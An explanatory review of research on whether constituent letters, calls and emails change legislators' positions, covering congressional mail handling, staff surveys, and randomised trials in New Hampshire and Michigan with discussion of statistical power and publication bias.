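# Does constituent contact change legislators' positions? Evidence from lobbying by voters and local advocacy groups

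## What is constituent contact, and how could it change a legislator's position?

Constituents are the people who live in the area a legislator represents. Constituent contact is any message, call, visit or meeting in which they express a view to that legislator or the legislator's staff. According to *Preaching to the Choir* (Broockman and Ryan, 2016), people get in touch to give an opinion on a bill, raise a new concern, praise or criticise the legislator, or get help with a government agency. Requests for help, known as casework, don't ask the legislator to vote a particular way. Political scientists disagree about whether the other kinds of contact change legislators' positions, and most of their evidence comes from the US Congress and the state legislatures.

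Much of this contact begins with an organisation. In grassroots lobbying, an organisation mobilises constituents to contact their own legislators about a policy. In direct lobbying, its own representatives contact legislators or their staff. In 2011, a coalition of health and school groups in Michigan used both in a campaign for a state law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes how a consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and put those who agreed to help straight through to their legislator. The firm's calls to voters were grassroots lobbying, and the voters' calls to legislators were constituent contact. Some coalition members also lobbied legislators directly, according to *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014), the academic paper on the campaign.

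The Institute for Justice's *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (2015), written to oppose state regulation of grassroots lobbying, defines it about as broadly as the definition above. The federal tax rule for charities, in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, is narrower. It covers only communications that refer to specific legislation, take a view on it and encourage the recipient to act, so a newsletter article that praises a pending bill but asks nothing of its readers doesn't count. When a group asks its own members to write to their legislators, the tax rules treat that as direct lobbying, according to a primer from the Collective Impact Forum. Spending that charities report as "grass roots" therefore leaves out much of what a political scientist would call grassroots lobbying.

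### What counts as a change of position

Studies use different measures of a legislator's position. Private opinion is what a legislator says in confidence, for instance in an anonymous survey. A public statement may be a speech or a social media post. Cosponsorship means formally adding one's name to a bill as a supporter before the vote, and a roll-call vote records each legislator's choice. Attention is different from position, because an office may spend more time on an issue without anyone in it changing their mind.

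Contact can change one of these outcomes without changing another. A member who cosponsors a bill after ten phone calls may have meant to vote for it all along, in which case the calls added a cosponsor without changing a vote. Sometimes procedure limits what researchers can measure. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures. Two of them concerned items in a state budget, which members neither cosponsor nor vote on one by one, so the researchers counted supportive tweets. Tweets can also fail as a measure. In another of the four experiments, none of the 196 legislators tweeted, with or without lobbying.

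### Four ways a message could matter

The simplest possibility is that legislators do not know which side their constituents are on and learn it from the mail. Broockman and Ryan cite research going back to the 1960s in which legislators often had a poor idea of opinion at home. In *Outside Lobbying*, his 1998 book on public appeals by interest groups, Ken Kollman held instead that officials usually have a fair idea of what people think about an issue but are much less sure how much people care, according to McKissick's review. If Kollman is right, a legislator learns almost nothing from a letter that reveals only its writer's side.

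Legislators can't easily observe how much voters care about an issue, because anyone can claim to care, but the effort a voter puts into a message helps them judge. Suppose a handwritten letter takes half an hour. A parent whose child has been bullied will write one to support an anti-bullying bill, and a neighbour who mildly favours the bill will not, so the legislator can tell them apart. If sending a message takes a single click, both will send it. In *Exploiting Information Power*, an undated draft of a textbook chapter, Cameron calls this the Pain Principle and concludes that the more campaigners do for the sender, the less legislators can learn from the message. Cameron quotes a lobbyist whose firm offered to compose the letter while the voter stayed on the phone, then wrote it out by hand on suitable stationery. The extreme case is the form message, which an organisation writes in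 advance and sends under many people's names.

Legislators care how strongly constituents feel about an issue because people who feel strongly about it vote on it. Kollman (1993), in *Outside lobbying*, the dissertation that preceded the book, argued that groups appeal to the public to give officials evidence that voters will punish them in elections. There need not be many letter writers. Good Authority's *Does Constituent Contact Matter?* (2013) points to the political scientist Doug Arnold's idea of "latent publics", voters who are not following an issue but might start to. A burst of letters may be an early sign of these voters.

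The volume of contact is an imperfect measure of how strongly constituents feel, for two reasons. First, some people act regardless of the merits. In the formal model in Lohmann's (1993) *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, a leader sensibly takes a cue from the size of a protest movement, but some extremists join it only to manipulate the decision. Second, with email, ten thousand messages cost about as much to produce as a hundred, as Cluverius (2017) argues in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, so legislators have to rely on whether they trust the source.

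Contact might also persuade legislators through argument. A school head, for example, can explain how a reporting requirement would affect the working week, which the legislator may not have considered. The writer doesn't have to be a voter in the district for this to work, and a professional lobbyist with a good briefing paper should be at least as persuasive.

Finally, a message may put an issue on a legislator's agenda. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the fact that legislators care about many policies but have time for few. It concludes that direct lobbying seldom changes minds and mostly helps allies do more of what they already wanted, by supplying information and labour. A constituent's call supplies neither, but it can prompt the office to look into a bill sooner, and what the office finds may turn the legislator for or against it.

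The mechanisms lead to different expectations:

| If contact works by... | More messages | More effort per message | Best sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| showing which side constituents are on | help at first, then add little | matters only as proof of a real person | a constituent whose view the legislator would not have guessed |
| showing how strongly they care | keep helping, unless sending is almost free | matters most | a constituent whose vote is in play |
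| supplying facts or arguments | add nothing once the point is made | matters through quality | whoever knows the subject, resident or not |
| putting the issue on the agenda | add little after the first few | need only be enough to get noticed | anyone the office will listen to |

The explanations in the table differ most on whether a fiftieth call still helps. It should if legislators respond to the intensity of constituents' views. In Michigan, however, the number of calls a legislator received made no detectable difference beyond whether the legislator was called at all. That result fits the other explanations better, though a single call can influence a legislator in several of these ways at once.

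### What pulls the other way

Legislators hear from many sources besides their constituents. Hall and Deardorff mention committee reports, party whips, cues from colleagues and calls from White House staff, and legislators also commission polls and read the local press. Party matters especially, since leaders can help or hinder a member's career and the member's primary voters tend to want loyalty. On a bill that splits the parties, a member may be 98% likely to vote with their party. Contact could lower that to 90%, and the roll call would almost never show this real change of mind.

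Legislators also have convictions. Some Michigan Republicans opposed the anti-bullying bill because they believed it was a way to promote gay rights, and a call describing the harm of bullying did not address that objection. Lester Milbrath, who studied Washington lobbyists in the early 1960s, concluded that most members of Congress "hear what they want to hear".

Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of Parliament owes them judgement as well as hard work, and betrays them by sacrificing that judgement to their opinion. Political theorists call a representative who follows their own judgement a trustee, and one who carries out constituents' wishes a delegate. A consistent trustee would give little weight to how many constituents write or how strongly they feel, but would still have reason to consider a good argument in a letter.

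### Why letters and votes go together anyway

Legislators who receive letters supporting a bill may vote for it far more often even if the letters have no effect, because people choose whom to contact. Lobbyists concentrate on their allies, avoid their enemies and approach the undecided infrequently, according to Hall and Deardorff's summary of the research. Hojnacki and Kimball (1998), in *Organized interests and the decision of whom to lobby in congress*, likewise found that groups gave priority to their allies in committee. Ordinary citizens also prefer to contact legislators of their own party. Even the correlation between letters and votes is hard to measure, since few people outside legislators' offices have the mail logs.

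Comparing legislators who receive letters with those who don't can greatly overstate the letters' effect if supporters write mostly to members who already agree with them. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, 50 are friendly to a bill and each have an 80% chance of voting for it, while the other 50 are hostile and each have a 20% chance. Letters have no effect, and supporters write to 40 friendly members and 10 hostile ones. On average, 34 of the 50 recipients vote yes (32 friendly and 2 hostile), compared with 16 of the 50 other members (8 friendly and 8 hostile). Support is therefore 36 percentage points higher among recipients (68% versus 32%), even though the letters changed no votes.

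A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages, which is easily confused with a percentage change. An increase from 32% to 68% is 36 percentage points, but more than 100 percent. The summary of Bergan's article is mistaken in giving "11-12 percent" where the main text has 11 to 12 percentage points.

Targeting can also hide a real effect. Suppose each letter now raises its recipient's chance of voting yes by 10 points, but campaigners write to 10 friendly members and 40 hostile ones. Recipients cast 21 yes votes out of 50, or 42%, while the others cast 34, or 68%. The letters appear to lower support by 26 points even though they raised it. A researcher could correct for this by comparing friendly members only with other friendly members, but friendliness can't be observed. Party and past votes are rough substitutes, and campaigners may know things about members that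 these measures miss.

### What random assignment does

If the campaigners instead choose the 50 recipients at random, each group will have, on average, 25 friendly and 25 hostile members, so without letters 50% of each group would vote yes. If letters add 10 percentage points, 60% of the recipients will vote yes, and the gap between the groups is the effect of the letters. The campaigners' judgement about whom to approach no longer affects the comparison. A study that does this with real contact and real legislators is a field experiment. A survey experiment randomly varies a hypothetical situation in a questionnaire and compares the answers. It is cheaper, but it doesn't show whether legislators would do what they say.

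Campaigns do not reach everyone on their list. Suppose the campaign phones its 50 offices and reaches only 40, and each call is as effective as a letter. Those 40 calls yield 4 extra votes, so the group votes yes 58% of the time, against 50% for the others. This 8-point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average difference between legislators assigned to contact and those not assigned, whether or not the contact took place. Looking only at the 40 offices reached would bring back the selection problem, because offices that pick up the phone may be friendlier. If the missed offices are unaffected, dividing 8 points by the 80% reached gives the 10-point effect of a completed call. The gap between assignment and contact is often small. In one of Camp and colleagues' experiments, a citizen advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators on the list.

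Drawing lots balances the two groups only on average. One draw might put 29 friendly members in the call group and 21 in the other, and some members will vote unexpectedly. The standard error measures how far an estimate would vary by chance. For two groups of 50 whose votes split about evenly, it is the square root of (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) + (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), which is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Statisticians usually call an estimate within about two standard errors of zero statistically insignificant, so an estimate of 8 points from this chamber would not count as evidence that calls work or that they fail. The range within two standard errors of 8 runs from minus 12 to plus 28, which includes both a backlash and a large gain in support.

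Researchers can narrow the range by sorting members into friendly and hostile before the draw and picking half of each group, which in the invented chamber cuts the standard error to about 8 points. Bergan and Cole did this in Michigan, sorting by chamber, party, committee, sponsorship of the bill, the district's voting and any earlier vote on bullying. Getting from 8 points down to 4 would take four times as many legislators, about 400, and few legislatures are that large. Studies therefore often count several bills per legislator. Camp and colleagues collected over 2,000 observations that way, though several votes by one legislator provide less information than the same number of votes by different legislators.

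Other problems remain even with random assignment. A member who gets no calls may hear from a colleague that voters are calling about the bill, which would usually shrink the measured difference between members who were contacted and those who weren't. Campaigners also insist on contacting some legislators, who then cannot be randomly assigned. Two of Camp and colleagues' experiments left out party or chamber leaders, in one case because the lobbyist had to be certain of contacting them, so those results describe members with less control over what comes to a vote.

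## What happens to a letter, call or visit inside a legislator's office?

Members of Congress receive far more messages than they can read, so their staff decide what reaches the members and in what form. If an aide records a four-page letter as one more "against" on a bill, the legislator may learn which side the writer takes, but not the argument or how much effort the writer made.

Offices handle constituent contact in different ways, though the main steps are similar. Abernathy's (2015) dissertation on House offices, *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, uses the remark "There are 435 different ways it's done" as a section title, referring to the House's 435 voting members.

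### From the inbox to the member

An intern often answers the phone, Representative Norma Torres of California told a House hearing in December 2025 (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), a study of how congressional offices learn what constituents want, reports that many offices then use the sender's contact details to screen out people who live elsewhere. Requests for help with a government agency go to caseworkers, and messages about policy go to the staff who handle the mail.

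The mail staff log each message in a database by topic and position. An entry may contain little more than "Pro" or "Con" and the bill number, according to LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, an article on a survey of staff from 26 offices. Offices once did much the same on paper. In the early 1960s, Abernathy notes, an aide sorted the letters, recorded the subject of each in a card file and passed the letter to a colleague to answer, and the member usually just signed the reply.

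Advocacy groups can send form messages to House offices through a system called Communicating with Congress, which keeps them apart from other mail. Its designers wanted to make mass mailings easier to sort, but Henderson and colleagues suspect that the system also makes them easier to ignore.

Staff can then look up how many people have written about a bill and how many support it, and they commonly do so before a vote or a speech. Each office does this by hand and only for its own mail, according to *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Ward, 2025), testimony from the official who runs the House Digital Service. The House as a whole therefore has no running count of the issues people write to it about.

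Most offices also compile a regular mail report for senior staff, often weekly, listing the issues that drew the most messages, but the member may never see it. Fitch (2019), in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, cited a study in which more than half of House members did not read their offices' reports on mass email campaigns. Bradford Fitch was then president of the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices and trains citizens to lobby them.

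When an issue draws enough messages, staff group them into a "batch" and write one reply, which usually sets out the member's position and what the member has done about it. In a small sample that Fitch's organisation examined, constituents opened fewer than 40% of the emailed replies. According to LegBranch, offices nonetheless evaluate mail staff on logging and answering messages, which gives the staff little reason to tell the policy team what they have read. AI is speeding up the replies. Ward testified that it already helps offices draft form letters, and the House planned to offer every office Microsoft's Copilot assistant from January 2026.

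Decisions on bills follow a different path. A legislative assistant writes a memo, which goes through the legislative director, and sometimes a senior policy adviser, to the chief of staff, who runs the office. Letters get into the memo if someone checks the database or remembers them. Visitors have an advantage because they may have talked to the assistant writing the memo, who can then draw on what they said rather than on a record of whether they were for or against the bill.

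### How much mail there is

Congress received 200 million emails and postal messages in 2004, four times as many as in 1995, according to a Congressional Management Foundation report that Fox News covered. Email accounted for the increase, since postal mail fell from 50 million items to about 18 million over the same period. Abernathy puts the House's part of the total at 23 million in 1995 and 109 million in 2004.

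The later totals are hard to reconcile. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members, put electronic messages at hundreds of millions a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Fitch's 2019 estimate for the House was 25 to 35 million messages a year from constituents, less than a third of the 2004 figure. Most recently, Noveck (2025) told the House in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, including requests for tours and help. The footnote to that number describes call centres in New Jersey and gives no source for the total.

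The estimates probably differ because they count different things. Fitch's covers only messages from constituents, while the 2004 total may include a good deal of mail from other people. Mail is unlikely to have collapsed after 2004, since a foundation study found that volume had grown by 200% to 1,000% over a decade, according to Roll Call's *Campus Notebook* (2011).

Fitch's range is equivalent to roughly 1,100 to 1,500 messages a week for each House office. Indigov, a company that sells constituent databases to Congress, says in its advertising that the average office receives more than 2,000 a week. At those volumes, twenty letters about one bill would be 1% to 2% of a week's mail.

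Fitch estimated that associations and nonprofits generate 75% to 90% of this mail. *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025) found that 21.7% of 1,001 adults said they had contacted or tried to contact a member of Congress in the past year. Other estimates run from 8% to 15%, and people tend to overstate their civic activity. Of the 219 who said yes, half had sent an email, 23% had called a district office, 14% had posted a letter or card and 10% had visited an office.

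Correspondence takes up half of all resources in many offices, according to the Congressional Management Foundation. Reading letters about bills also competes for staff time with casework, such as chasing late benefit payments. In Federal News Network's *Citizen reports of problems with government programs can reveal larger issues* (2026), Anne Meeker of the Constituent Services Institute described constituents' demand for help as higher than ever. Understaffing at federal agencies adds to caseworkers' load, according to a report by the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation covered in Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026).

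### What senior staff say they do with it

Henderson and colleagues studied senior congressional staff, who advise members on how to vote. In August 2016 they emailed a survey to all senior staff, and 101 people from 91 offices answered, a response rate of 9.6%. A year later they interviewed 18 senior staff, 13 of them chiefs of staff. Fifteen of the 18 worked in the House, and 11 worked for Democrats and seven for Republicans. The Republican members whose staff they interviewed were more conservative than the average Republican in Congress.

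In the survey, 76% of Democratic staff and 86% of Republican staff rated opinion in the constituency as at least "very important" to their advice, compared with 20% and 33% for national opinion. The interviews suggest a narrower role, as interviewees called the great majority of votes "no-brainers" that party or the member's record had already settled. Mail mattered more for deciding what to work on, which bills to cosponsor and how to vote on bills that cut across party lines.

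Offices rarely poll their districts on policy, so they often have to rely on their tally of constituent contacts. During the 2017 fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act, for example, one office counted how many correspondents opposed repeal, how many supported the repeal bill and how many thought it too weak.

The survey also included an experiment. Each respondent imagined that the office was considering a bill and had received letters about it. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters, the side they took, whether their wording was similar, and how the writers described themselves. Respondents then rated the letters from 1 to 4 on three questions. These are the average answers:

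| Letters | How likely to mention to the member | How significant in advice | How representative of constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 letters | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| 200 letters | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Opposing the bill | 2.97 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Supporting the bill | 2.77 | 2.44 | 2.29 |
| Different wording | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Similar wording | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
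| From "constituents" | 2.92 | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| From employees of a large local company | 3.00 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| From members of a citizens' group | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.94 |

Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the likelihood of a mention by 0.92 points (standard error 0.23). Going from 20 to 200 added 0.44 (standard error 0.23), just short of two standard errors. The extra 180 letters raised the weight staff would give the letters in their advice by only 0.15 points (standard error 0.19). The pattern resembles that of the Michigan calls, and both results fit better with contact putting a bill on the office's agenda than with legislators counting messages to measure the strength of feeling. The experiment is small, though, and can't rule out a sizeable gain from the larger pile.

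Similar wording lowered the letters' scores by 0.49 points for the chance of a mention (standard error 0.22) and by 0.46 points for weight in advice (standard error 0.16). It had no detectable effect on how representative staff thought the letters were. In the interviews, however, staff said they disregarded messages from online advocacy campaigns and considered them unrepresentative of constituents' views. One chief of staff recalled replying to a form email from a constituent who then denied having written.

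Employees of a large local company scored highest on all three questions, and members of a citizens' group scored lowest. On representativeness, employees scored 0.68 higher than group members, a gap of roughly three standard errors, calculated from the published averages and group sizes. People who simply called themselves constituents scored 0.29 higher than group members, which is under one and a half standard errors, and only 21 respondents read about group members. On that question, it is therefore fairly secure that employees rank above group members, but not that ordinary constituents do.

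Across all versions, nearly two-thirds of staff said they would be at least somewhat likely to mention the letters, but only about four in ten thought them at least somewhat representative. Many staff would thus tell the member about letters they didn't take as a guide to local opinion. One chief of staff explained in an interview that people who turn up to public meetings are unusual, but their neighbours rely on them for political information, so "maybe they're more important than the other 719,000 people."

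This evidence doesn't measure legislators' positions. Staff were predicting what they would do in a hypothetical case, and when an aide does mention a letter, the member still weighs it against everything else they know.

### When few people write

On most bills an office hears almost nothing from constituents, so staff seek out opinions, a practice that Henderson and colleagues call provoked petitioning. They ask people with a stake in the bill whether they have heard of it, how much it matters to them and what they think. For an education bill, an aide might phone teachers' unions, school administrators and the state government. Staff in the district gather opinions more slowly, by attending meetings of Rotary clubs, county boards and chambers of commerce and reporting back on what people raise.

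A single letter can sometimes lead to a bill. One legislative director described a constituent who wrote to complain about a change in federal law. The aide assigned to look into it found that a growing number of people around the country disliked the change, and the member introduced a bill to undo it. The letter alerted the office to the problem, and the office's own enquiries, rather than the volume of mail, led to the bill. Agenda-setting would ideally work this way. But this is one anecdote, and staff are less likely to tell interviewers about letters that led nowhere.

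When a member plans to vote for a bill that an influential group opposes, staff may also call the group simply to show that they have it in mind. To outsiders, these calls can look like the group is influencing the member.

Provoked petitioning favours people who are already organised. Staff ask those they know and trust, and a trade association with an office in Washington is easier to find than parents who have not yet heard of the bill. Henderson and colleagues conclude that the practice reinforces the advantage of the affluent and well organised, who also write more letters. A local advocacy group may also benefit. If it becomes the organisation an aide thinks of on its subject, the office may ask it for advice even when nobody is writing letters.

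### Do staff overstate how much they listen?

Congressional staff surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation attribute a great deal of influence to constituents. In its 2011 survey, most staff said that visits, mail and town hall questions have at least some influence on an undecided member, according to Henderson and colleagues. In another of its surveys, reported by Abernathy, 70% of staff called personalised messages "very important" for understanding constituents' views, and 77% said the same of events in the district or state. Only 4% said so of identical form messages, though another 52% called them "somewhat important". Only 3% of senior staff told the foundation that mass email has a lot of influence on undecided lawmakers, Fitch testified, while 79% of the people who run grassroots campaigns for associations and nonprofits called it their top strategy.

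Staff in the survey that LegBranch describes gave a much bleaker account. They said they used mail to get a rough sense of opinion and to decide how to reply. Junior staff, who log the mail, described much of it as poorly informed, too late or unrelated to anything the member was working on. The article concludes that contact by phone, email, letter or social media rarely influences policy, and it mentions earlier investigations that also found little sign that citizens' opinions feed into decisions.

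There are good reasons to discount the more optimistic answers. Congressional aides are expected to say that constituents come first. Henderson and colleagues admit that respondents may have wanted to make themselves or their bosses look good, though the survey promised confidentiality to reduce this. Fewer respondents rated re-election worries as important than rated constituents' opinions as important, although political scientists mainly explain legislators' attention to those opinions by their desire to be re-elected. More than nine in ten of the staff approached did not answer the survey, and those who care about constituent mail may have been more likely to reply. The foundation trains citizens to lobby Congress, so it benefits if people believe that good lobbying by citizens works.

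Wording matters too, because a question about influence on an undecided member describes a rare situation if most votes are no-brainers. An aide could truthfully say that mail sways undecided members and also that it almost never changes a vote.

Several studies have found that staff also misjudge what their constituents think. Even an office that took its mail very seriously would get local opinion wrong whenever the people who write hold different views from those who don't, so these errors don't show that staff ignore the mail.

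The bleak account covers only 26 offices, and the junior staff who log messages may not know what a chief of staff does with the tally. The two accounts are mostly consistent if senior staff see the tally, at least on prominent issues, while the arguments in the letters stay in the database. In that case letters could still show a legislator which side people are on, or alert the office to a bill, but their arguments would seldom persuade.

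### Whom the member has in mind

Contact may also work over months or years, by shaping whom a legislator thinks of as affected by a policy. The political scientist Kristina Miler interviewed more than 80 randomly chosen House members and senior staff about their districts. Respondents thought of fewer than a third of the constituents in their district who were relevant to an issue. On health care reform, for example, the relevant constituents would include doctors, hospitals, patients, businesses, trial lawyers and insurers.

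Miler found that how often a group contacted the office was the most consistent predictor of whether the member thought of that group. If a district's doctors called about once a month and its hospital administrators never did, the member was three times as likely to think of the doctors. Mail and personal contact both helped, and calls and visits were especially effective on prominent issues. House members were far more likely to take part in committee hearings on behalf of the constituents they thought of. Members who thought of a wider range of constituents sponsored more bills and voted more moderately.

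Nobody assigned the doctors to call, so the comparison is open to the same selection problem as comparisons of letters and votes. Doctors may call a member often because that member already works on health policy and would have thought of them anyway. Groups that call also tend to have other advantages. Miler's earlier work, as summarised by Henderson and colleagues, found that staff were more likely to notice constituents who gave money as well as those who made contact. The threefold difference is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the effect of regular calls. Miler also points out that the people most likely to write or call are white, educated and wealthy, so a member who relies on contact to picture the district will tend to overlook everyone else.

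## Do calls and emails from constituents change votes?

A trial can avoid the selection problem in Miler's interviews, but it needs a live bill, a recorded vote and a campaign willing to leave some legislators uncontacted. Only three trials appear to have randomised constituents' messages across legislators and then checked how those legislators voted, all in US state legislatures. Daniel Bergan, who studies advocacy campaigns at Michigan State University, ran the first in New Hampshire, using emails. He ran the second in Michigan with Richard Cole, using phone calls. Alan Yan ran the third.

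Bergan's two trials produced estimated effects of 20 and 12 percentage points, which are very large for a few messages. The trials are the best evidence that such messages change votes.

### Emails in New Hampshire

*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan 2009) reports an experiment run while the coalition Clean Air Works for New Hampshire was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. Bergan worked on the campaign with the American Cancer Society, according to Bergan's opinion piece in Bridge Michigan. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), a guide for campaigners, describes the design. Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups. The coalition used its email software to ask supporters to write only to legislators in the first group, and Bergan compared how the two groups voted on two pivotal roll calls.

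In *Ask the expert*, Bergan (2023) put the gain in support on those votes at 20 points. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online post that recommends messaging campaigns, gives 20 points in its main text and 12, the Michigan result, in a footnote.

According to the same post, legislators in the first group received about three emails each. Taken at face value, the result means that about three emails per legislator changed the votes of one in five. The post's author found this shocking until working out that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The author also suspects that most of the emails were form messages, though Bergan's paper doesn't specify. If so, they were far more effective than congressional staff say form messages are in their own offices.

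With two groups of 60 and a vote that splits about evenly, the standard error is roughly 9 points. An estimate of 20 points is just over two standard errors from zero, and two standard errors on either side of it gives a range of 2 to 38 points. Counting both roll calls and adjusting for party would narrow that range somewhat.

The 120 legislators were also fewer than a third of the 424 in New Hampshire's legislature. If the coalition had picked members it thought it could win over, the 20-point estimate would overstate the effect on an average legislator.

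### Phone calls in Michigan

The Michigan trial covered 148 legislators across both chambers. Bergan and Cole sorted them by likely predictors of the vote, then randomly assigned each to receive no calls from the campaign or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. According to the notes to *Call Your Legislator*, tests showed that members' voting records, party, gender and districts did not predict their assigned group. Differences at least as large as those between the four groups would arise by chance 92% of the time.

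The consulting firm's callers told voters about Matt Epling, a Michigan student who had died by suicide after older students assaulted him. If voters agreed to be connected to their legislator's office, the callers asked them to give their name and urge support for the bill. The legislator usually learned little more than that a particular constituent wanted a yes vote. The firm spread the calls evenly over two weeks, so even the legislators targeted for the most calls got only six or seven each working day.

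On final passage, legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes than those assigned to none. This is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being assigned to receive calls, whether or not the calls were made. An early abstract of the study, reprinted in Washington Monthly, attributed the 12 points to "being contacted", while the published version has the more accurate "being targeted by constituent contacts". The two effects probably differ little, since the number of calls made was close to the target.

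Bergan and Cole adjusted the estimate for each member's ideology, which they measured from the member's other votes. Their conclusions held when they instead used earlier votes on bullying and sponsorship of earlier bullying bills. Membership of the state senate was the only control variable with a statistically significant coefficient. The senate had passed its own anti-bullying bill earlier that year, and critics objected that it exempted certain behaviour. Bergan and Cole suggest that press coverage may have pushed senators to support the later version.

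Bergan and Cole also tested whether the effect of the calls varied with ten characteristics of legislators, one at a time. Only the difference between Republicans and other members was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Even if none of the ten characteristics made any difference, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰, treating the tests as independent).

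Bergan later wrote that the influence of calls "does not appear to differ for different legislators", but the trial is too small to support much confidence in that. The standard error of the difference in effect between two halves of a sample is about twice that of the overall effect, so the calls could have worked 20 points better on one party than the other without the trial reliably showing it.

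### Yan's trial and the missing replications

According to Camp and colleagues, Yan's *Do Interest Groups or Constituents Influence Roll-Call Votes?* (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's legislation. There was "some evidence" that calls from constituents did persuade them. This is the most useful comparison in the three trials because one study tested both kinds of caller. If constituents' calls worked only by putting a bill on the office's agenda, a call from the group's staff should have worked too. But "some evidence" is a weak claim, and the difference between a null result and a faintly positive one may be due to chance. Camp and colleagues' 2023 reference list names no journal for Yan's paper.

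Nobody appears to have replicated any of the three trials, and there seem to be no new ones from 2024 to 2026. Magee counts four experiments on grassroots lobbying, but two of those randomly assigned whole communities to an organising campaign against under-age drinking and did not measure legislators' votes. In another experiment, also reported by Washington Monthly, Daniel Butler, Christopher Karpowitz and Jeremy Pope had people send about 1,000 letters to nearly 500 state and federal offices. They found that the offices were more responsive to requests for help than to letters about policy.

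There seems to be no trial outside the United States either. *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes* (Malesky, Todd and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned members of Vietnam's National Assembly to receive briefings on public opinion, not messages from citizens. The closest British study is *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues). In the summer of 2019 People's Vote, the main campaign for a second Brexit referendum, emailed a random four-fifths of its 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed one, asking them to write to their MP. Of those it emailed, 3.4% wrote through the campaign's website, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The emails produced an extra 3,344 messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each.

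The campaign randomized supporters, so it had no comparison group of MPs and could not tell whether the messages changed any votes. Randomizing MPs might not have helped much. People's Vote needed only seven more of the 346 MPs, or 2%. If 5% to 10% of these MPs would have switched to supporting a referendum anyway, a trial that left half of them uncontacted would have had a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Emails could have secured the referendum through an effect too small for the trial to detect.

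### What a trial of this size can detect

Statisticians usually call an effect reliably detectable if a study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to be that far from zero, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors farther out, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

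In Michigan, the standard error depends on how many legislators were in each group and what share would have voted yes without calls. That share can hardly have been above 88%, or there would have been no room for a 12-point gain. The table gives the smallest reliably detectable effect for three levels of support and two ways of dividing the 148 legislators. They are split either in half or into four equal groups, with 37 legislators receiving no calls and 111 receiving them.

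| Support without calls | 74 not called, 74 called | 37 not called, 111 called |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 points | 26 points |
| 65% | 19 points | 24 points |
| 80% | 15 points | 19 points |

Grouping legislators before random assignment and adjusting for ideology would have made the trial more sensitive. If those steps explained a third of the variation in votes, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would fall by nearly a fifth, to about 12 to 21 points. So even on the most favourable assumptions, the trial could reliably detect only effects about as large as the one it found. It would usually have missed a true effect of 5 points, which would still be valuable to a campaign.

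The same arithmetic for New Hampshire, with 60 legislators in each group and an even vote, gives about 26 points.

### Why small trials that succeed tend to exaggerate

*Writing Your Representatives* describes both of Bergan's results as statistically significant. For a 12-point estimate to be significant at the usual level, its standard error can't be much more than 6 points. If it is 6, only estimates of about 12 points or more would be significant, whatever the true effect. The next table shows what happens if researchers run many such trials.

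| True effect | Trials with a significant positive result | Average estimate in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10% | 15 points |
| 8 points | 27% | 15 points |
| 12 points | 52% | 17 points |

The last column barely changes. If calls really add 4 points, the few trials that pass the test will show an effect nearly four times that size, so someone who reads only those trials will find it hard to tell whether the true effect is 4 points or 12. This can happen even when every researcher reports an honest estimate, because the estimates that pass the test are the ones that chance has pushed upwards.

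The Michigan estimate of 12 points is about the smallest that could have been statistically significant with a standard error of 6. The New Hampshire estimate is also close to its threshold, which is about 18 points with a standard error of 9. Two results just above the threshold are to be expected if the true effects were smaller and chance raised the estimates, but they would not be surprising if the true effect were 12 to 15 points.

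Weighting the two estimates by their assumed precision gives an average of about 14 points with a standard error of 5. How much to trust that average depends on what effects seemed plausible before the trials. A sceptic might have thought, before seeing either trial, that a handful of messages would almost certainly move support by less than 10 points in either direction. Combining that view with the data by the standard method gives a range from roughly 0 to 14 points and a best guess of about 7, which could still decide a close vote.

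Publication bias would mean the true effect is smaller still. If calls add 4 points and ten teams each run a trial like Michigan's, on average one will get a significant positive result. If journals publish only that one, the published record will consist of a single 15-point effect. Two published trials are too few to test for publication bias, and both come from the same researcher, so no independent team has confirmed the size of the effect.

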